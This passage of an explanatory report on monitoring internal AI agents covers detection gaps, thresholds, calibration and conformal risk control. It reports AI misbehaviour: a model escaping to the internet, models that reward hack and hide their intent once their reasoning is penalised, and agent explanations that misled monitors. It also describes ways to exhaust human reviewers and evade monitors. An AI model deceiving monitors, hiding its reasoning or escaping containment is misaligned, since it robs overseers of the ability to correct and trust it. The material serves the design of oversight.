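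A developer could look for gaps like this by regularly sending a harmless test record that should trigger a flag through every route that agents or users can take. If the flag doesn't arrive, something is broken. An absence of false alarms can also reveal a gap. At even one false flag per million exchanges, Anthropic should have seen about 133 false flags on the feedback platforms, so a total of zero would have been a strong sign that the classifier was off.

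Both checks require a complete list of the places where models run, which is hard to keep. Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search relied on an AI agent and missed another set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. That set contained the fourth incident, and Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

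thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, uses the same episode to question Anthropic's argument that it would notice a seriously misaligned model. The company had not noticed the unintended internet access until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Anthropic partly concedes the general point. The Next Web quotes it as saying that the contractor gap suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

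### What GovAI wants companies to publish

Outsiders have to rely on the results that AI developers choose to release. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation GovAI, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have not published enough for outsiders to judge how well their offline monitoring works. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything on the subject.

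GovAI criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag artificial attacks, but not how often those transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. Anthropic's April document does contain one result of this kind, the four transcripts out of five. It does little to answer the criticism, because the interval is 28% to 99% and there is no equivalent test for the first monitor.

GovAI also thinks that OpenAI's success in flagging every case its employees had reported means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

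GovAI recommends that companies:

1. Report what fraction of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. Report what fraction of artificial attack transcripts the pipeline sends to human review.
3. Report what fraction of those transcripts the human reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the artificial attacks similar to the attacks that a real misaligned model might attempt.

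The first three matter because losses at successive steps compound. The table shows what happens to 100 bad transcripts at the invented developer. It uses the earlier rates for the two stages, with two added assumptions: 10% of transcripts bypass monitoring, and reviewers miss 30% of the bad transcripts they read.

| Step | Share of bad transcripts that continue | Number remaining |
|---|---|---|
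| The transcript reaches the monitor | 90% | 90 |
| The first stage flags it | 90% | 81 |
| The second stage passes it on | 80% | 65 |
| A human reviewer escalates it | 70% | 45 |

If the developer published only its first-stage recall, readers would see 90%, while the whole process catches 45%.

Anthropic said in August 2026 that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Diario TI reports that OpenAI monitors all internal Codex traffic and, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment where the model can use tools. These statements describe what the systems should cover, and outside testing is still necessary because METR and Redwood Research found gaps in the Codex coverage earlier in the year.

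OpenAI has also given some detection times, such as 30 minutes in the replay and 15 minutes in the September escape. To follow GovAI's fourth recommendation properly, it would have to report times for a whole set of tests and state which attacks its monitors never detected. An average over only the detected attacks would improve if a monitor stopped catching the difficult ones that take longer to detect.

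The fifth recommendation is the hardest to follow because there are few real attacks to compare with the artificial ones. Developers can at least publish recall separately for each type of test, as Anthropic did, and explain how they made the transcripts. Readers can then see that the first monitor's recall was 97% in one test and 72% in another, and decide which test is closer to the behaviour that worries them.

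## How to set thresholds and decide what a flag may trigger

Once a developer has measured its monitor's performance, it has to decide what score should trigger a response and what that response should be. Sending a transcript to a reviewer, pausing the agent and imposing a lasting penalty do very different amounts of harm when the flag is false, so a single threshold can't suit all three.

### Ranking transcripts and stating probabilities

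A monitor ranks well if it gives bad transcripts higher scores than acceptable ones. Researchers usually measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Calibration is separate from ranking. If a developer halved every score from a well-calibrated monitor, the ranking would stay the same but the probabilities would be wrong. A monitor that gave each of the invented developer's transcripts a score of 0.01% would be perfectly calibrated, because one in 10,000 is bad, but useless for choosing which ones to read.

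A good ranking is enough to decide what to read first, but to decide whether a flag justifies a pause, the developer also needs to know roughly how likely the flag is to be correct.

To check calibration, a developer groups transcripts by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its transcripts that reviewers judge bad. These are invented results for a test set of 1,000 transcripts, half of them bad.

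| Score | Transcripts | Average score | Found to be bad | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 400 | 10% | 60 | 15% |
| 20–80% | 200 | 50% | 100 | 50% |
| 80–100% | 400 | 95% | 340 | 85% |

This monitor is overconfident at both ends. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between score and outcome weighted by the size of each group, is 6 percentage points. Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between each transcript's score and its outcome (1 for bad, 0 for acceptable).

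The simplest fix is to replace each score with the share found in its group, so that a transcript in the top group gets 85% instead of 95%. The developer should then check the new scores on different transcripts, because they will automatically fit the ones used to calculate them.

An average error can be misleading when bad behaviour is rare. In real traffic, nearly every transcript falls into the lowest-scoring group, so the average may look excellent even if the few high scores, which lead to action, are badly wrong. Reporting the error separately for the high-scoring groups is safer.

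### Correcting for the real base rate

Scores calibrated on a half-bad test set are far too high for ordinary work. The developer can correct them with the odds form of Bayes' rule:

corrected odds = odds from the score × (real prior odds ÷ test-set prior odds)

A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The prior odds were 1 to 1 in the test set but are 1 to 9,999 in the hypothetical developer's traffic. The corrected odds are therefore 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%.

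| Score calibrated on a half-bad test set | Probability when 1 in 10,000 is bad |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 0.09% |
| 99% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 9% |
| 99.99% | 50% |
| 99.999% | 91% |

After the correction, a flag with a score of 99.9% is probably false, while one with a score of 99.999% is probably correct. Few developers could tell these scores apart by testing. If a score of 99.999% is accurate, only one in 100,000 test transcripts with that score is acceptable, so a test set of a few thousand can't confirm it.

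The correction also assumes that only the base rate has changed. If acceptable transcripts are harder to tell from bad ones in real work than in the test set, the corrected probability will still be too high.

### The cost rule

Suppose p is the probability that a transcript is bad, C_FP is the cost of acting on an acceptable transcript, and C_FN is the cost of failing to act on a bad one. Acting does harm only if the transcript is acceptable, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_FN. Acting is therefore the better choice when

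p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

Only the ratio of the losses matters, so any unit will do. Suppose the hypothetical developer sets the loss from a miss at 1,000.

| Action | Cost if the flag is false | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads the transcript | 1 | 0.1% |
| Pause the agent | 100 | 9% |
| Impose a lasting penalty, such as closing a customer's account | 10,000 | 91% |

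A flag from the hypothetical first stage is correct 0.9% of the time, which justifies human review but not a pause. If the flag also passes the second stage, it is correct about 13% of the time, which justifies a pause. Even in the three-stage system whose errors had no shared cause, flags that passed every stage were correct only 70% of the time, which is too low to justify a lasting penalty.

Pausing on all 10,089 first-stage flags would do harm worth 999,900 (9,999 false flags at 100 each) and prevent harm worth 90,000. Pausing only on the flags that survive the second stage would do harm worth about 50,000 and prevent harm worth 72,000.

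But the 13% is an average, and some flags may fall well below it. When both stages misclassified security patches as an intrusion, precision after two stages was only 5%, so pausing agents on every surviving flag would do more harm than good. If the developer knew that flags on patch installations were nearly always false, it could leave those agents running and pause the others.

The rule also assumes that acting on a flag prevents all the harm. If an offline monitor typically raises its flag when half the damage is done, a pause prevents harm worth only 500, and the threshold rises from 9% to about 17%. The flags that survive the second stage would then no longer justify a pause.

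For the same reason, the case for a lasting penalty is usually weaker than the table suggests. Once the developer has paused an agent, the immediate danger is over, so a penalty prevents only harm that might happen later. If preventing that harm is worth 100, the threshold for the penalty is 99%.

### When the costs are disputed or unknown

Few developers could defend a figure of exactly 1,000 for the harm of a miss, since people may picture different incidents. Security staff may think of a break-in at another company, while the engineers whose work stops may think of an agent that reorganized the wrong folder. It helps to calculate the thresholds for a range of values and see whether the decision changes.

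| Action | Miss costs 100 | Miss costs 1,000 | Miss costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human look | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Pause | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| Lasting penalty | 99% | 91% | 50% |

At 13%, a flag justifies human review in all three columns and a penalty in none of them. People who disagree about how bad a miss is can therefore still agree on those two decisions, and they only have to settle their disagreement to decide whether a flag should trigger a pause. If they can't, they could set different thresholds for different kinds of behaviour, such as a low one for mass deletions and a higher one for minor breaches of instructions.

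Uncertainty about precision can be harmless in the same way. The blind review of 300 invented flags put precision between about 0.2% and 2.9%. With a miss weighted at 1,000, that whole range is high enough to justify human review but too low to justify a pause, so a more precise estimate wouldn't change either decision.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how a team weighs the two errors. A team that pauses agents only above 90% is treating a wrong pause as nine times as bad as a miss. People who have never put a number on how bad either error is may find it easier to judge whether that ratio is right.

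A monitor's errors may also harm others besides the developer. A developer that closes an innocent customer's account loses some revenue, while the customer may lose access to work it depends on. If the developer counts only its own losses, it will set the threshold too low. When the victim of a miss is an outside company, as Hugging Face was, counting only its own losses will lead the developer to set the threshold too high.

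### Capping the false positive rate

A developer can decide how many false alarms it will tolerate, then choose the threshold that catches the most bad behaviour within that limit. This method requires no estimate of the base rate or of how harmful mistakes are, which makes it convenient for researchers comparing detectors.

Even under the 1% cap, precision depends on the base rate. On ordinary work, 0.9% of the invented monitor's flags are correct, compared with 48% on riskier work where one transcript in 100 is bad. Pausing every flagged agent would therefore be sensible on the riskier work but a serious mistake on ordinary work.

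A cap can also cause a monitor that ranks cases well to catch nothing. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads data containing an attacker's planted instructions. The probes used the agent's activations just after it had seen the instructions to predict whether it would obey them. The agent tried each case ten times.

One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts. But at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it flagged none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas a strict limit on false alarms means flagging only the highest scores, and the probe did not separate the attempts well in that range.

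False alarms sometimes exceeded the caps. At thresholds meant for 10%, the two main activation-based monitors raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of the 75 cases with at least one safe attempt. Gao calculates that a result as bad as 18.7% would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The distributions evidently differed, although the test was small and had fewer cases of obedience than the 40 Gao required in advance.

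An overall cap on false alarms can also hide a much higher rate in some settings. A monitor that read only the visible text wrongly flagged 2.7% of cases overall, but 14% of those involving Slack. Someone whose agents worked mainly in Slack would have had false alarms at about five times the overall rate.

Probes did better on two other benchmarks, where monitors that combined activations with text caught 64% and 72% of positive cases at thresholds set for a 5% cap, compared with 38% and 61% for text alone. On a fourth benchmark, Gao set no threshold because there were only 23 independent groups of acceptable runs to calibrate on. The formula that gave 299 runs for a 1% cap gives a minimum of 59 for a 5% cap and 29 for a 10% cap. A monitor with no threshold raises no alarms, and Gao rightly does not count that as a false positive rate of zero.

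### Letting reviewers' time set the threshold

Many teams base the threshold on the number of flags that people can read. If the invented developer's reviewers have 20 hours and each flag takes five minutes, they can read 240 of the roughly 572 flags that remain after the second stage. The developer sets the threshold so that reviewers receive only the 240 flags with the highest scores.

This keeps the queue manageable, but the threshold then depends on the volume of work instead of the danger. If traffic doubles and the reviewers' hours don't, the threshold has to rise, and reviewers miss transcripts they would have read last week.

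The cost rule can show when a team is too small. Suppose the scores don't distinguish between the surviving flags, so each has a 13% chance of being correct. Reading the remaining 332 would cost 332 and find about 42 bad transcripts, which would avoid about 42,000 in harm if acting on them prevented all of it. The developer should therefore pay for the extra 28 hours of review. It should stop adding reviewers when the next unread transcript has less than a 0.1% chance of being bad.

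That calculation assumes a person reads the last flag as carefully as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what might happen if they don't. The study used 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many chosen to be ambiguous or disguised. Turan, the only labeller, classed 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A language model scored the unclear cases from 0 to 100 for risk, and simple rules scored the rest. Actions below a threshold went ahead automatically, and the others went to a person.

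Turan assigned a penalty of 1 to asking a person about a safe action, 5 to allowing an action that needed approval, and 50 to allowing one that should have been blocked. Turan then compared thresholds.

- With Claude Haiku as the scorer, the cheapest policy was to send every action to a person. Avoiding all misses meant escalating essentially all the safe actions as well.
- At a threshold of 10, the system escalated 88% of safe actions.
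- At a threshold of 35, it escalated 26% of them.
- With the stronger Claude Sonnet as the scorer, the cheapest threshold was 10, so a few actions could go ahead without review.

Escalating everything had the lowest total penalty largely because of the choice of actions. Under Turan's penalties, allowing all 125 actions would total 1,810 and escalating all of them 73. In ordinary work, where perhaps one action in 10,000 should be blocked and the rest are safe, allowing all 10,000 would total 50 and escalating them all 10,000. Turan acknowledges that the 50-to-1 penalty ratio is a choice and that a less extreme one would change which threshold has the lowest total.

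The labels are also open to dispute. Turan had a language model label the actions in a cautious role, a pragmatic role and one strict about compliance. The three sets of labels agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52). The model labeled 87 actions safe in the pragmatic role and 45 in the cautious role.

For the simulation, Turan assumed a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews. Each further review lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

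| Reviews before tiring | Share of actions escalated at the best threshold | Dangerous actions that get through at that threshold | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending fewer actions to the reviewer let fewer dangerous ones through. Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to exhaust a reviewer who tires after 25 actions. When the system escalated 88% of harmless actions, an attacker who used 50 of them got the malicious action approved 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack didn't succeed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions.

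No people took part in this work, and Turan says the result follows from the assumption about tiring. The hospital studies found effects ranging from a tenfold delay to almost none, so a developer can't take the best escalation rate from this table. The developer would have to measure how its own reviewers' accuracy changes over a shift, perhaps with planted cases.

### Conformal risk control

A threshold that gives 1% false alarms on a sample may, by chance, give more on new data. Conformal risk control allows for this by choosing a slightly more cautious threshold, which provides a statistical guarantee. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues use this method to build a simple monitor called the CRC Monitor.

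1. A separate model, the verifier, scores the output after each step. A low score means that the output is probably unsafe.
2. The monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below the threshold, which is the same at every step.
3. To choose the threshold, the developer collects outputs that it knows to be safe.
4. For each possible threshold, the developer counts how many of these would have set off an alarm at any step.
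5. The developer then picks the highest threshold that satisfies the condition below.

(n ÷ (n + 1)) × measured false alarm rate + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ chosen limit

Here n is the number of safe outputs. The condition is the same as (false alarms + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ limit, which amounts to counting the next, unseen output as a false alarm. With 999 safe transcripts and a limit of 1%, the invented developer could accept a threshold that wrongly flagged nine of them, since (9 + 1) ÷ 1,000 is exactly 1%.

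The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. In this example, the true false alarm rate would be somewhat above 1% for about 46% of those samples and below it for the rest. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a method that keeps the rate within the limit for a chosen share of samples, such as 95%. For 95%, the developer would need a stricter threshold, which by an exact calculation allows only four false alarms among the 999 transcripts.

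Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor on solutions to maths problems and on harmful conversations. They compared it with E-valuator, a method by Sadhuka and colleagues that uses the whole history of scores. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* gives most results as charts, but a summary, *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, lists approximate figures for a 20% limit on false alarms.

| Test | Caught by CRC Monitor | Caught by E-valuator | Average progress before a CRC Monitor alarm | Average progress before an E-valuator alarm |
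|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong maths solutions by Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Wrong maths solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful outputs (FineHarm) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Harmful conversations (Anthropic Red Teaming) | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The simpler monitor did about as well on three of the four tests and usually raised alarms earlier, but it caught far fewer of the harmful conversations in the Red Teaming data. FineHarm's verifier had extra training for that kind of detection, while the Red Teaming test used a general-purpose safety model.

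The guarantee limits false alarms, but it does not ensure high recall. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the maths verifier with the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words, which take less compute to obtain. Recall at a limit of about 30% then fell from over 90% to around 50%.

A 20% limit is also far too loose for rare behaviour, because it would allow the hypothetical developer about 200,000 false flags. To set the limit at 0.009%, the rate at which half of the developer's flags would be correct, the condition needs at least 11,111 safe transcripts.

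The method can cap the miss rate instead of the false alarm rate, which E-valuator can't do. The developer calibrates on bad transcripts and accepts however many false alarms result. A 10% limit on misses requires only nine bad transcripts, but they must be typical of the bad behaviour the monitor will encounter. That is doubtful for AI agents, because their worst incidents have often been of a kind nobody had tested for.

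Every version of the guarantee assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Gao's thresholds had such a guarantee, but false alarms still ran at nearly twice the intended rate. A new model, a new kind of task or a change to the monitor's instructions could break the assumption. Calibrating on artificial tests could also break it, since OpenAI found that some models respected warnings more often in real work than in comparable tests. A developer should recalibrate after each such change and check the threshold against a recent random sample.

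*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes an AI judge that gives a verdict only when its uncertainty is low, with a guaranteed limit on the share of those verdicts that are wrong. For rare misbehaviour, this guarantee is almost worthless if it covers all verdicts together, because a judge that cleared every one of the invented developer's transcripts would be wrong only 0.01% of the time. To be useful to a reviewer, the limit would have to apply to the flags alone, which would make it a guaranteed minimum precision, and the calibration data would need a realistic base rate.

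*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) finds a similar mismatch in systems that sort security alerts. The usual conformal guarantee limits how often the true answer falls outside the system's set of plausible answers. Some of those errors occur on alerts that the system passes to a person, and cause no automatic action. At one setting, all the errors were of that kind, so the risk of a wrong automatic decision was zero. The paper therefore recommends reporting the rate of wrong automatic decisions directly.

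### Safeguards before a consequential action

A threshold of 91% is hard to reach with monitors alone, so a developer that wants to impose a lasting penalty will usually need other evidence. In the invented example, 72 correct and 500 false flags remain after the second stage. Suppose the developer then checks each flag against network logs, which support 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 65 correct flags and five false ones, a precision of 93%.

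This works only if the logs come from a separate source, as the satellite and radar data did at NORAD. If a second model read the same transcript, counting its agreement as more evidence could be double counting.

While the check is under way, the developer can take steps that are easy to undo, such as suspending an agent's access to outside systems or letting it read files but not delete them. Making an action easier to reverse lowers the threshold for taking it. If the invented developer could resume a paused task with almost no loss, and the harm from a wrong pause fell from 100 to 5, the threshold would drop from 9% to 0.5%, and even a first-stage flag would justify a pause.

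OpenAI's service for customers doesn't yet allow that, because it provides no general way to resume a stopped conversation. Customers can reduce the damage by saving an agent's progress regularly.

Anyone a penalty would harm should be able to contest the flag before the penalty takes effect. For AI agents, this is usually the user who set the task or the team that runs the agent, who may know about a permission that wasn't in the monitor's input. They need to see the evidence, and the person who decides should read the original transcript, not only the monitor's summary. Michigan's unemployment system treated a failure to reply as an admission, and reviewers of AI flags shouldn't do the same. The agent's own explanation can be useful, but someone has to check it, because agents' explanations have misled monitors before.

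If a flag turns out to be false, the developer has to correct it everywhere it was sent. It can do this only if it has kept the flag's ID and a list of the tickets, summaries, training sets and customers that received it. OpenAI's documentation describes a notification for new alerts but none for withdrawn ones, so customers who want accurate records have to mark false alerts themselves.

These safeguards take time and money, and applying all of them to every human review would be excessive. The developer can match the safeguards to the thresholds, so that a review requires only a flag, a pause requires a second stage and a way to resume, and a lasting penalty requires separate evidence and a hearing.

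### When to act before checking

Sometimes the harm would be complete before anyone could check the flag. Suppose a monitor flags an agent that seems about to delete a hospital's only copy of its patient records, and the developer rates the harm of a miss at 100,000. The harm of a wrong pause is still rated at 100, so the threshold is 0.1%. A first-stage flag with a 0.9% chance of being correct is well above that, which justifies stopping the agent at once, even though the developer would stop about 111 harmless tasks for each real deletion it prevented.

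The time available for a check varies by case. In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack, a person would have had more than a day to read the evidence, but in the September escape the model reached the internet before anyone could look. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI afterwards paused frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened containment. This was a much larger step than stopping one agent, and OpenAI took it after a person had reviewed the case.

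The need to act quickly justifies only the smallest action that stops the harm. It can justify delaying a deletion for an hour, but not closing the account or recording a violation, because the developer can do either just as easily later. An automatic stop could end after a fixed time unless a person extends it, so that a forgotten false alarm doesn't become permanent. The developer should base that time on how quickly its reviewers respond, since a stop that ends on a Saturday is of little use if nobody reads alerts until Monday.

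Stopping an agent can itself cause irreversible damage, for example if the agent is halfway through moving a database. For such tasks, the developer can decide in advance at which points a monitor may interrupt, or have the agent finish the current record before it stops.

### Why OpenAI doesn't penalise flagged training samples

When a monitor flags a model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged, because penalising misconduct that shows up in the model's reasoning may teach the model to hide it.

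OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported early evidence for this. OpenAI used a language model to read the written reasoning of models that exploited loopholes in their tasks. These models often stated their intentions openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack". When OpenAI penalised these "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models hid their intent. The company recommended against strong pressure on models' reasoning during training, though it acknowledged that such pressure might improve performance in the short run.

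A more precise monitor wouldn't remove the problem. The cost rule assumes that acting on a correct flag does no harm, but here even a correct penalty may make later monitoring worse. If that harm outweighs the benefit of correcting one sample, the penalty isn't justified, however likely the flag is to be correct. A false flag would do further harm by punishing acceptable behaviour.

The disadvantage is that the model keeps its reward for misbehaving, and Anthropic's experiment with 80 exploitable training environments suggests that this can make a model considerably worse. A developer can limit the damage by repairing the task so that the loophole no longer earns a reward, whatever the model writes in its reasoning. Someone has to find the loophole first, and the monitor's flags are a good place to look.

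OpenAI still considers flags when deciding whether to continue a training run, so they influence which models it keeps training, but much less directly than a penalty on each sample would. Keeping flags out of the rewards also means that training doesn't have to wait for the monitor to finish each investigation.
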